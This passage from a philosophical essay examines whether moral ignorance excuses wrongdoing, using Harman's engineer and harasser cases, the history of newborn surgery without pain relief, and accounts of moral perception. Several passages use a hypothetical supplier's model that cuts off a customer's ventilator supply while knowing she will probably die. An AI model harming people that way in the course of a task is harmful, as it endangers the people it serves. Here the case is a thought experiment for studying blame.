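Harman does not solve the puzzle, but keeps the verdicts on all three agents and says that the view needs more work. Harman acknowledges that others may take the puzzle as a reason to give up the claim that moral ignorance never excuses.

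### What Emily misses and what Harry misses

*On Moral Ignorance and Mistakes of Fact* (Abbate 2020) offers a solution that preserves the asymmetry. According to a summary from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, it argues that we ought always to blame the morally ignorant but shouldn't always blame people who make mistakes of fact in moral contexts. Any such solution has to show that Emily and Harry are on opposite sides of that division, although both had the relevant information and both failed to realise something.

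The difference seems to show when we ask whether the sentence that would have corrected each agent can be written without moral terms. For Emily, the sentence is "If you cut out this part of the wall, all ten people will get out." An engineer with no moral opinions could have told her that. For Harry, the sentence is "This is sexual harassment" or "You are mistreating her". Without the moral vocabulary, that becomes something like "You keep making advances to a subordinate who keeps refusing them", which he already knows.

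Harman's other work gives the test a role in explaining blame. In both the 2011 paper and the later one, Harman says that failing to believe a moral truth isn't blameworthy when it results from a blameless false belief about a non-moral matter. Emily thinks Plan A is permissible because she falsely believes it is the best plan available, which is a belief about walls and people, so her moral mistake isn't blameworthy. In the later paper, Harman also holds that people who act on a false moral view are to blame for the act only if they are to blame for the view. Together, these claims imply that Emily is blameless. Harman doesn't apply them to her, and they can solve the puzzle only if Harry's error doesn't also rest on a blameless non-moral mistake.

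The ventilator case shows how the test works when both errors have the same victim. Version B is like Emily's case, because the supplier's model missed a subtraction. In version C, the model does not judge that cutting the customer off would harm her. Trying to state this without the word "harm" gives "She will die", which the model has already logged as probable. Version C is therefore like Harry's case, unless "harm" turns out to be an ordinary descriptive word.

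The test identifies what kind of mistake an agent has made, but not whether the agent has an excuse, because people can be at fault for non-moral mistakes too. Harman describes someone who smells a gas leak during a blackout and lights a match to find the way out. The person could have realised that this might cause an explosion, and may be to blame for not realising it, even though no particular step would have guaranteed the thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a similar case from the philosopher George Sher. Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot van for what should be a few minutes, gets caught up in a long dispute at her children's school and forgets about the dog. Most people would say she is to blame, even though she wasn't indifferent to the dog. Emily has an excuse because she was missing something non-moral and was not at fault for missing it. The model in version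 B meets only the first condition, because it skipped a subtraction that a child could do, whereas Emily thought until the oxygen ran low.

Perhaps the verdicts on Emily and Harry depend only on how difficult the inference was, and not on whether the mistake was moral. Emily's reasoning was hard, whereas Harry could easily have noticed that Tess's refusals mattered. People often treat difficulty as a reason for less blame, but Hartford (2022), in *Difficulty & quality of will*, points out that it sometimes seems to have little or no bearing on how we judge responsibility. Harman's cases also give some reason to doubt that difficulty explains the verdicts. Harman blames both the Harry who lives before anyone talks about sexual harassment and the Harry who has merely got the definition wrong, even though the first has a harder task. Someone who thinks that difficulty is what matters should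 treat them differently.

Another suggestion is that the two agents would react differently to the truth. Emily would abandon Plan A as soon as someone showed her Plan B, but Harry might also stop as soon as someone convinced him that he was harassing Tess. If both would stop, only their motives might distinguish them. Emily would change plans for the sake of the tenth person. Harry has known all along that Tess doesn't want his attention, so if her refusals didn't stop him but the word "harassment" does, he seems to care more about not being a harasser than about her. Alternatively, the word might make him see for the first time what the refusals meant to her. It is then less clear that he lacked concern, and he begins to look like someone whose moral perception failed.

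### If harassment is a matter of description

The test classifies Harry's mistake as moral because the missing sentence contains the words "sexual harassment". Someone could deny that these are moral words. A company's policy can define sexual harassment by listing the conduct it covers, such as repeated unwelcome advances by a manager. An investigator with no opinion about whether such conduct is wrong could still decide whether Harry's fits the list. On this view, Harry is wrong about what a term covers, like someone who thinks a whale is a fish.

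This would be a problem for Harman. If Harry thinks he is doing nothing wrong because he holds an innocent but false belief about what counts as harassment, and that belief is non-moral, then the principle that excuses Emily would excuse him too, and the asymmetry thesis would still be true.

Whether this view of the term is right is a large question, and philosophers don't treat the definition as something one can simply look up. *Stop Thinking (So Much) About ‘Sexual Harassment’* (2014) argues that attempts to define the term have dominated philosophers' work on the subject and crowded out other topics, such as the responsibilities of bystanders. If philosophers settle the boundaries partly by asking which conduct is objectionable, and why, the term isn't purely descriptive. That still doesn't help Harry much, since repeated advances to a subordinate who has refused every one are clearly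 harassment on any plausible definition.

The objection doesn't help Harry even if the term is purely descriptive. Suppose "sexual harassment" just means conduct such as repeatedly pressing an unwilling subordinate for sex. Then Harry knows he is doing exactly that and has only failed to call it sexual harassment. A man who takes other people's wallets has no excuse if he has never learned the word "larceny" or thinks it only covers livestock. Harry would have learned nothing new about Tess from the word, whereas Emily would have learned something new about the building from Plan B.

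The objection also doesn't apply to the other version of Harry. Nobody around him uses the term, so he isn't wrong about what it covers. He has missed only that his conduct is wrong, and perhaps why. Harman thinks either version will do for the argument, which suggests that the argument doesn't depend on the term.

These replies point to a better test, which doesn't depend on which words are moral. We can ask whether learning the missing item would change what the agent thinks is happening and will happen. Emily would come to expect ten survivors from a cut she hadn't thought worth making. The model in version B would come to expect the ventilator to stop. Harry would still expect Tess to refuse him again and not to welcome being asked. He might start to worry about a formal complaint, but his picture of what he is doing to Tess would stay the same. The model in version C would still expect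 that the customer will probably die.

This version of the test gives the same results as the original, whether or not "harm" and "harassment" are moral terms. It also suggests a way to repair the concern condition. We could ask how Emily responds to what she believes is happening and expects to happen, rather than how she feels about acts with some feature she knows of. She expects nine people to live and one, whom nobody could save, to die, and she does the best she can by all of them. Harry responds to Tess's refusals by asking again. People can respond to a result they have foreseen even if they call it by the wrong name, but not to one they haven't foreseen.

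The repair has limits. Suppose a woman leaves an awkward fact out of a letter, knows what the reader will wrongly conclude from it, and thinks of this as tact. Persuading her that it was deception wouldn't change her beliefs about the reader or the letter's effects, so the test groups her mistake with Harry's. But she may be a thoughtful person who got a close call wrong, and it seems harsh to blame her as one would blame him. A defender of the asymmetry thesis can reply that her wrong is smaller and deserves less blame. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that she cared too little about the reader, which is what Harman's view of blame requires.

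### The parity theorist's answer

A parity theorist doesn't need any of these conditions. On this view, Emily's blamelessness is fully explained by the fact that she didn't know she was doing anything wrong and clearly isn't to blame for her ignorance. The theorist doesn't need to explain why Sam's knowledge that he keeps slaves makes him guilty, because Sam may not be guilty. If some versions of Sam are guilty, the theorist will explain their guilt differently, for instance by saying they were at fault in how they came by their moral beliefs. Harman grants all this and accepts that the puzzle arises only for people who think that moral ignorance doesn't excuse.

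Emily's case also weakens one of Harman's arguments against parity. In *Ethics is Hard!*, Harman compares two principles about when a person who has managed her beliefs properly can be blameworthy.

- The weaker principle says that she is to blame only if she believed she was acting in some way, and acting in that way is wrong.
- The stronger principle adds that she must also have known that acting in that way is wrong.

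In another example of innocent poisoning, a woman gives her sick husband what she has every reason to think is a cure. She doesn't believe she is poisoning anyone, so the weaker principle already excuses her. Harman concludes that cases of non-moral ignorance give us no reason to accept the stronger principle, which is the one that would make moral ignorance an excuse.

Emily's ignorance is non-moral, but the weaker principle doesn't obviously excuse her, because she believed that her act had feature α, and acts with that feature are wrong. The stronger principle excuses her, since she didn't know that such acts are wrong. Harman limits the weaker principle to knowledge of what one is doing "qualitatively described". Otherwise it would fail to excuse the wife, who knows that she is giving her husband *this stuff*, when giving him this stuff is in fact wrong. That limit doesn't exclude feature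 α, because Emily could describe it entirely in measurements and laws, without pointing at anything.

Harman prefers another principle to both of these, on which people who have managed their beliefs properly are to blame only for subjectively wrong acts, meaning acts they should not do given their whole epistemic state. Most people would say that Emily did what she should have done, given her information. But that information included feature α, which implies that Plan B would work. So the principle excuses her only if we judge her by the conclusions she had reached and ignore those she could have reached with more time or insight.

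Harry hadn't concluded that he was harassing anyone, which matters if we judge him by the conclusions he had reached. Harman would answer that moral beliefs affect what is subjectively wrong only by giving evidence for non-moral ones, so Harry's failure to reach a moral conclusion makes no difference. That answer works only if the conclusion he missed is a moral one, or if it adds nothing to his view of the facts, like a new word for conduct he already knows about. The parity theorist can reasonably complain that the principle doesn't explain the difference between Harry and Emily without a separate account of what each missed.

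Parity has its own problem, since it may excuse Harry. Levy notes in *Does Moral Ignorance Excuse?* that philosophers and ordinary people have been reluctant to excuse moral ignorance, and Harry's case shows why. Most people would blame a man who says "I know she has refused every time, but this isn't harassment," and few would first ask how he came by his definition, which is the main thing a parity theorist would want to know.

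The answer depends on the kind of parity theorist. A volitionist will blame Harry only if he at some point realised that he ought to look into the matter and chose not to. Few harassers do that, so most would be excused. Parity doesn't require such leniency. The philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls capacitarians blame people for what they should and could have been aware of, given their evidence, abilities and opportunities. They seem committed to parity, because they excuse anyone who could not reasonably have known better, on moral as well as factual matters. They could blame the Harry with the narrow definition, who had only to ask a colleague or read the company's policy. They would find it harder to blame the Harry who had no concept of harassment, unless they think he should have known better after four refusals.

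## Surgery on newborns without pain relief: errors that are partly factual

Emily the engineer and Harry the harasser each failed to realise one thing, so we could ask whether that thing was moral. Real mistakes often rest on several beliefs at once. Into the 1980s, surgeons regularly operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief. Their hospitals routinely gave anaesthetics to adults, and the doctors would surely have agreed that it is wrong to cause needless pain. Their reasons for treating babies differently varied from doctor to doctor, and only some of those reasons were factual.

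The practice was common in surgery to close the ductus arteriosus, a vessel that lets blood bypass the lungs before birth. It normally closes soon after birth, but in premature babies it often stays open, and a surgeon may have to go in through the chest and tie it off. Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues (2017), in *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, cite a report from the 1980s that 77% of newborns having this operation received only a muscle relaxant or a muscle relaxant with nitrous oxide. A muscle relaxant paralyses the patient but doesn't relieve pain, and nitrous oxide is too weak to be the only anaesthetic for chest surgery. A paralysed baby also can't cry or pull away, so the surgeon sees none of the usual signs of pain.

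### Why doctors thought babies did not need it

*Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (Anand and Hickey, 1988), a review first published in 1987, collects the reasons doctors gave. Early studies of the developing nervous system had concluded that newborns react to painful stimuli without involving the cortex, and don't perceive or locate pain. Newborns also lack some of the myelin that insulates nerve fibres and speeds up their signals, so many doctors inferred that the pain pathways were not yet working. Others argued that a high pain threshold would protect babies during birth, or that babies can't interpret pain as adults do because they may not remember it.

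*Infant Pain Denial* (Fernández-Fontecha, 2025) traces this scepticism from 1890 to 1950 through the child study movement, behavioural psychology and paediatrics, and links ideas about children's pain to the rivalry between these disciplines for recognition.

Anand and Hickey answer most of the arguments with anatomy. Even in adults, pain signals travel along fibres with little or no myelin. A lack of myelin only slows a signal, and in a baby the signal has a shorter distance to travel. A newborn's skin has at least as many pain-sensing nerve endings per unit area as an adult's. On memory, they cite a randomised study in which 90% of circumcised newborns behaved differently for more than 22 hours after the procedure, compared with 16% of uncircumcised ones. In a similar study, babies circumcised under local anaesthetic didn't show these changes.

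A second worry was about the drugs. *Fetal Pain*, a recent review, even maintains that clinicians who withheld pain relief in the 1980s cited the risks of opiates, not evidence that babies were insensitive to pain. Opioids can stop a patient breathing, and doctors had little guidance on doses for very small babies. But by 1981 the anaesthetists Robinson and Gregory had shown that premature newborns could safely have opioid anaesthesia. Anand and Hickey complain that even Robinson and Gregory's paper justified the technique with "philosophic objections" and gave no physiological reason for it. Robinson and Gregory had apparently decided to treat babies' pain without waiting for proof that they feel it.

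The reasoning that should have led doctors to use an anaesthetic is short:

1. Causing a patient needless pain is wrong.
2. Operating on this baby without an anaesthetic will cause her pain.
3. The pain is needless, because she could safely have an anaesthetic.
4. So operating on her without one is wrong.

A doctor who thinks newborns feel nothing rejects step 2, and one who thinks fentanyl will kill the baby rejects step 3. Both are making factual mistakes, although calling pain "needless" also involves judging how much risk is worth taking to prevent a given amount of pain. A doctor who accepts that the baby will suffer, but thinks it hardly matters because she won't remember, makes a different kind of mistake. He may be right about her memory, but he is wrong to think that unremembered pain doesn't count. Few doctors would apply that idea to an adult who had taken a drug that erases memory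 of the operation.

### What Anand's trials measured

For an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Metabolic and endocrine effects of surgery and anaesthesia* (1985), Anand took blood samples from 29 newborns before surgery and over the following day. Their stress response was larger than an adult's but much shorter, and it varied with the anaesthetic. Anand then ran three randomised trials. One compared 36 general operations done with or without halothane, an anaesthetic gas. The other two tested the opioid fentanyl, in 16 premature babies having the ductus arteriosus tied off and in 13 newborns having heart surgery.

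The trial in premature babies became the best known after the *Lancet* published *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987). All 16 babies received nitrous oxide and the muscle relaxant d-tubocurarine, much as most babies having this operation did at the time. Eight of them also received fentanyl, at 10 micrograms per kilogram. Adrenaline, noradrenaline and several other stress hormones changed significantly more in the eight without fentanyl, as did blood glucose and lactate. On the second and third days after surgery, the urine of these eight also contained significantly more of a marker of muscle breakdown. They had circulatory and metabolic complications too, but with only eight babies in each group, the trial is better evidence about hormones than about recovery. Anand and two co-authors concluded only that fentanyl "may be associated with"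 a better outcome.

Other trials had similar results. Yuki and colleagues report that in the halothane trial, the babies who did not receive halothane had more complications, including gastric bleeding and abnormal heart rhythms. In a later comparison of newborns having heart surgery, those under deeper anaesthesia had less sepsis and fewer deaths.

These are measurements of stress, and a body can show stress without feeling anything. Anand and Hickey write that none of their data show whether newborns experience this as pain in the way that older children and adults do. They still conclude that "humane considerations" should apply to newborns as forcefully as to anyone else in a similar situation. The physiology makes it much more likely that newborns feel pain, but it doesn't settle the ethical question of how sure a doctor has to be before treating it.

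*Does the Fetus Feel Pain* (1996), an editorial in the Catholic medical journal CMQ, describes a similar point that Peter McCullagh makes about kittens. Nobody can know whether an injured newborn kitten has the emotional experience that the standard definition of pain requires, yet most people think it wrong to injure one. (The editorial also questions official advice that a fetus can't feel pain before 26 weeks.) If McCullagh is right, many people already apply the rule against causing pain to animals whose experience they can't verify. Doctors who demanded more proof for a human baby were then applying a stricter standard than they would for a kitten, and no discovery about nerve fibres would have corrected that.

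### What anaesthetists believed and what they prescribed

If the error had been entirely factual, doctors who believed that newborns feel pain would have treated it. *Paediatric anaesthetists' perceptions of neonatal and infant pain* (1988) reports a survey answered by 60 of the 66 members of the specialists' association in Britain and Ireland. Most believed that even newborns feel pain, but they were reluctant to prescribe pain relief.

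According to the CMQ editorial, eight of the anaesthetists (13%) thought that babies in their first week don't feel pain, four (7%) thought the same of babies between a week and a month old, and fourteen (23%) were undecided. These percentages fit a total of 60. If the fourteen were undecided about the youngest babies, then 38 of the 60, nearly two-thirds, believed that babies feel pain in their first week.

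The eight who denied that newborns feel pain were mistaken about a fact, and so had a reason to think that operating without an anaesthetic caused no pain. The fourteen who were undecided had made no false judgement, but they still had to choose what to do. A doctor who thinks there is an even chance that a baby will feel pain, and who has a safe drug available, doesn't need to settle the question before using it. An undecided doctor who gave no pain relief must therefore have thought the drug dangerous, required too much certainty before treating pain, or given the matter little thought.

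The 38 are the most interesting group, because the belief that would correct the eight was one they already had. There are at least three explanations for their reluctance:

- They feared the drugs, which is a factual matter if the fear was mistaken.
- They believed that babies feel pain but couldn't tell when a particular baby was in pain. The survey lends this some support, since the signs that the anaesthetists relied on most were potentially misleading. This would also be a factual failing, like that of the supplier's model in version B of the ventilator case, which had the general information and drew no conclusion about the customer in front of it.
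- They thought the pain of a newborn mattered less than that of an older patient. This is a moral error.

The survey doesn't show how many doctors belong under each heading, and one doctor could belong under all three. Reluctance to prescribe also doesn't necessarily mean operating without an anaesthetic. The survey covered opioids and regional anaesthesia, and a doctor wary of both could still use a gas such as halothane.

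A few years later, 352 American specialists in newborn care answered similar questions for *Neonatal pain* (1993). Nearly all believed that even the most premature babies can perceive pain. Most said they always advocated anaesthesia during surgery, but their use of pain relief afterwards varied more. Those who thought newborns feel less pain gave less pain relief and were more inclined to think the drugs too dangerous.

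By 1996, the British and Irish association had grown, and a new questionnaire went to 151 members. CMQ reports that all the anaesthetists now believed that newborns feel pain, and that nine in ten always or usually gave opioids for major surgery.

Belief didn't have the same effect on smaller procedures, such as taking blood from a baby's heel. *Pain and pain management in newborn infants* (1997) found that doctors and nurses believed such procedures caused significant pain that was not treated as well as it could be. They had no false belief about pain or about what babies were owed. Other things kept them from treating it better, perhaps habit, staffing or doubts about which treatments work. For *Changes in Physicians' Perceptions and Practices on Neonatal Pain Management* (2021), Agakidou, Tsoni and colleagues surveyed Greek doctors in 2000 and again in 2019, and every respondent in both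 years believed that newborns feel pain. Yet according to the protocol for *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia*, the average baby in intensive care has ten painful procedures a day and gets specific pain relief for less than a quarter of them, even counting comfort measures such as skin contact with the mother. The trial aimed to find out whether morphine helps with such procedures, so part of the shortfall may reflect real uncertainty about the drugs.

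The factual error therefore explains much about surgery but little about everything else. It also seems to have been smaller than in the popular account, where doctors simply thought that babies felt nothing. By 1988 most of the British and Irish specialists had rejected that idea, but their practice lagged behind their beliefs.

### A father, a farm boy and a colonist

The standard philosophical examples of mixed ignorance are harder to divide into moral and factual parts than the case of the anaesthetists.

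Rosen describes an ordinary American father in 1952 who pays for his sons but not his daughters to go to college, and sees nothing wrong with this. Rosen thinks he may well be blameless for much the same reason as the Hittite lord, since few people around him would have questioned it. Unlike the lord, the father probably has some factual beliefs that support his view. He may think that girls are less suited to study, or that a daughter will marry and never use her degree. He may also simply think that a son's prospects matter more.

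The second belief, that his daughter would get less use out of a degree, might have been true, because in 1952 many employers would not have hired her for work that needed one. Correcting his facts would then change nothing, but his treatment of her would still be unfair. His reasoning fails because he uses one injustice to justify another.

Arpaly's example is Solomon, a boy who grows up in a small, isolated farming community and believes that women are much worse than men at abstract thinking. Everyone he knows agrees, and the women around him have had no chance to show otherwise. Arpaly then imagines him at a university, studying alongside women who are clearly good at abstract thinking. His belief was an honest mistake if he now changes his mind, but it looks like prejudice if he keeps it despite the evidence.

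Elinor Mason thinks Solomon is morally ignorant, Philip Robichaud thinks he is factually ignorant, and Wieland thinks his ignorance is a mix of the two. They agree about what happens in the story. The wording of Solomon's belief supports Robichaud's reading, since psychologists could test a claim about who is good at abstract thinking. In favor of Mason's reading, someone who thinks this way about women will usually also fail to take them seriously, and it is hard to imagine the first attitude without the second. Wieland's reading is the natural compromise, but it assumes that we can identify both a factual belief and a moral belief in Solomon and show that one supports the other.

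That assumption is doubtful for some beliefs. Some colonists denied that indigenous people were human. This was biologically false, and the colonists had plenty of evidence against it, including children with one indigenous and one colonist parent. But people who said it meant that indigenous people lacked the rights colonists had, or that nobody need think about their suffering, and were rarely making a claim about biology. A colonist probably held "she isn't human" and "I can take her land" as a single belief, rather than inferring the second from the first.

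Hartford argues in the 2019 paper that some single beliefs are both moral and factual. If so, the colonist's ignorance can't be classed as one kind rather than the other, and the asymmetry thesis, on which factual but not moral ignorance excuses, can't settle whether he is excused. Hartford concludes that little should depend on the distinction.

A defender of the asymmetry thesis could answer that the colonist holds a factual belief about bodies and ancestry and a moral belief about who has rights, even if he never separated them. He could be innocently wrong about the first and still be to blame for the second. This answer works best when someone could hold the factual belief without the moral one. Someone could think that a group of people was a different species and still think it wrong to hurt them, just as most people think it wrong to hurt kittens. The answer works less well for a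 phrase like "it's only a reflex". A doctor who said this of a crying newborn was describing what happened in her nervous system and also dismissing it as something that needed no response, and he may not have held these as separate opinions. Anand and Hickey note that the word "pain" normally has strong emotional associations, and that "nociceptive activity" would strictly be the correct term for what they measured in babies. The choice of term already affects how urgent the matter sounds.

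The other reply is that a distinction can be real even if some cases are unclear. Anne, who puts cyanide in the coffee thinking it is sugar, is still factually ignorant, and the Hittite lord is still morally ignorant, however we describe the colonist. Hartford's argument is strongest against the view that every ignorant wrongdoer is either factually or morally ignorant, and that his guilt depends on which. It is compatible with a weaker asymmetry, on which a wrongdoer has a better excuse the more of his error is factual. To apply that view, we would need a way to tell how much of an error is factual.

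### Supplying the missing fact

One way to tell how much of an error is factual is to correct the agent's factual beliefs and ask him to judge the act again. Suppose a doctor operates on babies without an anaesthetic because he thinks they can't feel pain. We would convince him that they can, change nothing else, and ask whether operating this way is wrong. If he now says it is, his earlier judgement depended on the false belief. If he says it isn't, his judgement depends on something else, and any error left after we correct all his relevant factual beliefs is moral. In mixed cases his judgement may change only partly. He might agree to use anaesthetics for major surgery but still see no need for them when he circumcises a baby.

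This correction test is related to asking whether a missing item would change what Emily or Harry expected to happen. That question classifies one thing an agent has missed, whereas the correction test can be run on someone with many beliefs, without knowing in advance which of them matters. Arpaly's story about Solomon at university is an example of the test. In the ventilator case, version A passes easily, because the model would leave the supply on if someone added the ventilator to the file. The test does not apply to version C, because the model has no false factual belief to correct.

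Something like the test took place in medicine between 1988 and 1996. Anaesthetists who doubted that newborns feel pain disappeared from the surveys, and opioids became normal in major surgery. But doctors learned several things in that period, so the change doesn't establish that their error had been factual all along. The trials suggested that opioids were safe enough to use and that babies did better with them. A doctor could have started prescribing fentanyl to reduce complications, without thinking about pain. The people who replied in 1996 also weren't all the same people as in 1988, so some of the change may have come from new members with different training.

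The test can also make a factual error look like a moral one. Take a doctor who believes both that newborns feel nothing and that opioids will stop them breathing. If we correct only the first belief, he will go on withholding the drug because of the second, and we might wrongly decide that he doesn't care about babies. Many of the 38 anaesthetists who believed in newborn pain may have had the same fear about breathing. The test works only if we correct every false belief that bears on the act, and an outsider may not know them all.

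The opposite problem arises when people believe what it suits them to believe. A father of four who can afford college for only two has a motive to think that his daughters wouldn't benefit, and a colonist who wants land has a motive to think that its owners aren't people. Such a man may pass the test. Once someone forces him to accept the truth, he may agree at once that he acted wrongly, because he never held a principle that permitted it. But his false belief came from the same self-interest that the principle was supposed to restrain, so it wasn't the source of the wrong. The test shows that his judgement depended on the false belief, but not why he held it.

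Other people with convenient beliefs fail the test because they replace each reason as they lose it. The literature on newborns contains many such reasons: babies don't feel pain, or they feel it less, or they won't remember it, or the drugs are too dangerous. Tyler (1988), in *Pain in the Neonate*, calls the arguments for not treating newborns' pain "rationalizations", which implies that the practice came first. The American survey of 1993 could support this. The belief that newborns feel less pain is separate from the belief that opioids are dangerous to them, but both are convenient, so it is suspicious that the same doctors tended to hold both. But a doctor who trained in the 1960s would have learned both ideas from the same teachers, and could have held them sincerely, without any wish to spare himself trouble.

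To tell these two doctors apart, we would have to see how each handled evidence. The one with out-of-date training should accept a good trial of fentanyl about as readily as a good trial of an antibiotic. The one protecting his routine will raise objections to the fentanyl trial, such as its having only sixteen babies, that he wouldn't raise against an equally small trial whose result he liked.

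## A subway passenger and a mother-in-law: not seeing that something matters

The doctors who withheld pain relief had reasons, good or bad. Some people go wrong without any reasons, because what should have stopped them never strikes them as important. In version D of the ventilator case, the note about the ventilator plays no part in the model's decision. Several philosophers hold that such lapses are failures of moral perception, and that neither moral nor factual ignorance explains them.

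### Three people who miss something

In a 1991 essay, reprinted in his book *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1994), Lawrence Blum argues that moral philosophers write mostly about rules, choices and obligations, and neglect how people come to see a situation as one that calls for a moral response. Excellent principles and good deliberation may not help an agent who doesn't recognise that she is in a moral situation.

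In Blum's best-known example, John and Joan are sitting next to each other on a fairly full subway train. A woman standing nearby is finding it harder and harder to hold her two full bags of groceries. John has noticed the woman but not her discomfort, while Joan sees it clearly. In Wright's (2007) retelling in the *Review Journal of Political Philosophy*, what Joan perceives already gives her a reason to help, and John will probably stay in his seat. Blum attributes John's failure to self-absorption or lazy attention, not callousness.

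John may simply not know that the woman is uncomfortable. That fact can be stated without moral terms, and he would learn something about her if someone told him. He is like Emily, the engineer who missed the better rescue plan, except that Emily's problem was hard and John only had to look up. He would be misapplying a principle only if he had noticed the woman's straining arms and could describe them afterwards, yet it still didn't occur to him that there was anything for him to do. Such a person is possible, but Blum's John needn't be one.

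Blum has a similar case about a taxi. Tim, who is white, is waiting near a black woman and her daughter when a cab drives past them and stops for him. He gets in, relieved. He saw everything that happened, but it doesn't occur to him that the driver may have passed them over because of their race. He has failed to draw an inference about the driver's motives, so he is more like the model in version B, which didn't do the subtraction.

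Theresa, who runs a department, is a better example. Julio, who works for her, has developed a painful condition in his leg and asks her to help adapt his job. Theresa accepts that the company must accommodate him, and she knows that he is disabled and in pain. Yet she keeps offering him less than he needs and gives him the impression that he ought to pull himself together. According to Blum, she never fully takes in what the condition means for Julio.

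She could fail Julio in the same way without making a factual mistake about how much his leg hurts. Suppose a doctor's report describes how far he can walk, how often the pain wakes him and what an hour of standing does to him. She believes the report and summarises it accurately for her own boss, but she could still offer Julio a stool when he needs different hours. She would then be giving his pain about as much weight as another employee's wish for a desk by the window, despite having a sound principle and a correct description of his condition.

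The other famous example comes from Iris Murdoch's essay "The Idea of Perfection", included in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A mother-in-law, M, thinks that her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife, D, good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar and tiresomely juvenile. M is always polite to D and never lets any of this show. Murdoch lets us suppose that D has since emigrated or died, so that nothing D does can change M's mind. But M reflects that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and she decides to look again at D. Gradually D comes to seem refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and spontaneous rather than undignified.

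Murdoch designed the case so that M gets no new evidence, but some of what changes may still be factual. If M decides that D was abrupt because she was shy, and not because she lacked respect, M has changed her mind about D's motives and would now make different predictions about how D would behave at a funeral. The more interesting change is in how M evaluates D's manners. "Vulgar" and "refreshingly simple" can describe the same manners, and differ mainly in whether the manners count against D.

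The example is also limited because M treats D well throughout, so there is no wrong act to excuse, and it is hard to say which principle she misapplied, beyond something like "judge people fairly". A change of view need not be an improvement either, since a sentimental woman might talk herself into approving of anyone her son brought home. The example works only if we imagine, as Murdoch asks, that M looks at D justly and lovingly. Theresa's is therefore the stronger case here, because she acts, her act wrongs someone, and we can fill in whatever facts we like.

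### Rules that come before principles

The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman offers one explanation of why Theresa's principle isn't enough. A plan of action passes Kant's test, roughly, if one could will that everyone act on it. The result depends on how the agent describes the plan. John's plan is to read his newspaper until his stop. It passes because it leaves out the woman with the bags, and anyone could will that everyone read until their stop.

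Herman argues in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993) that agents therefore need some moral knowledge before they can use the test, which she calls knowledge of the rules of moral salience. People learn these rules through a moral upbringing. The rules pick out the features of a situation that need moral attention, for instance that a plan would hurt somebody or would work only by deceiving her. They don't settle what to do. Someone who has learned that deceiving people always needs a justification still has to work out whether she has one.

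Herman's account allows two explanations of Theresa's failure. She may lack a rule of salience, perhaps that an employee's chronic pain calls for more than the legal minimum. In that case she doesn't know a general moral truth, and her failing is ordinary moral ignorance. Or she may have the rule but fail to apply it when Julio walks into her office. Another rule about when to use the first wouldn't reliably help because, as Kant argued, no rule can supply the judgement needed to apply rules. Herman's account explains well why principles can't work alone, but it leaves open which explanation is true of Theresa, and only the second gives us a new kind of failure.

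DesAutels (2012) argues in *Moral Perception and Responsiveness* that people have to frame a situation before they can think about it, and that no set of explicit rules of salience, written in advance, can tell them how. They also have to frame it in real time, and they can't always consciously direct what they perceive. John, who has only until the next station, can't run through a list of everything about his fellow passengers that might matter. This is a serious objection to relying on a checklist, but it is less serious for Herman, because people who have absorbed a rule of salience don't have to consult it, just as competent drivers notice brake lights without reciting the highway code.

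### What McDowell thinks no code can capture

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, goes further and denies that anyone could write down what a good person knows. A kind person behaves kindly whenever the situation requires it, and because it requires it, so she must be aware of the requirement each time. McDowell calls her reliable sensitivity to such requirements a kind of perceptual capacity. She needn't think of her act as kind. It is enough if it strikes her as the thing to do, so on McDowell's account she can act well without classifying her act in the words of any principle.

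In McDowell's example, someone misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friend and her knowledge that the friend is open to being comforted together explain what she does. But she also knows about the party, and someone else with the same concern and knowledge might have gone to it. The two would differ in which fact stands out to them. McDowell thinks that a fully virtuous person in this situation would no longer see the party's attractions as a reason to go, rather than seeing them as a reason that the friend's trouble outweighs.

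This fits Theresa well. She knows about Julio's leg and she knows about the department's budget, and the budget is what stands out.

McDowell first appeals to experience to support his claim that no code could capture this sensitivity. However subtly someone wrote out his moral outlook as rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck him as wrong, even though he hadn't changed his mind. Many people doubt that judgements could be consistent without a rule behind them, and McDowell replies with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 gets everything right up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008. He insists that he is going on in the same way, and nothing he did earlier ruled this out. McDowell argues that even in arithmetic people stay in step because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again, and that the idea that grasping the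 rule guarantees this is an illusion. If arithmetic can be objective when it depends on this shared sense, so can moral judgement, even where a person has run out of arguments and can only say, "You simply aren't seeing it."

The claim that moral outlooks can't be codified is controversial, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* treats it as a prominent position. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, describes a dispute in which both sides accept that people perceive moral properties but disagree about whether rules are essential to perceiving them. McDowell's argument from Wittgenstein is a defence against the charge of inconsistency, and it leaves open whether moral outlooks can in fact be codified. The only support for saying they can't is the observation about awkward cases, which McDowell thinks will persuade any "unprejudiced eye".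 Even if they can't, a short rule would have prevented Theresa's particular mistake: "When someone tells you how bad the pain is, plan the work around that."

It is also awkward to cite McDowell in support of a third kind of failure alongside moral and factual ignorance. He defends Socrates' idea that virtue is knowledge, and so denies that anyone could see a situation exactly as a virtuous person sees it and act otherwise. Someone who acts badly has at best a clouded view, for instance because a desire gets in the way. On this view, Theresa would lack knowledge of what Julio's situation requires of her. That is moral knowledge, although she couldn't get it from any sentence. If this makes her morally ignorant, her ignorance is quite unlike that of the Hittite lord, who had a belief that somebody could have contradicted.

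### Whether it is really seeing

Some philosophers take the talk of perception literally. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, holds that people can perceive injustice and wrongdoing, though not in the way they perceive colours and shapes. On his account, we perceive a wrong by perceiving the ordinary features that make it wrong, much as we greet a neighbour by waving. A bystander who watches a thief violently seize an old man's wallet has a sense of wrongdoing that is integrated with the sight of the theft. Audi thinks that such perceptions can give us moral knowledge. Someone without the necessary moral sensibility could see every detail of the same theft without perceiving that it was wrong.

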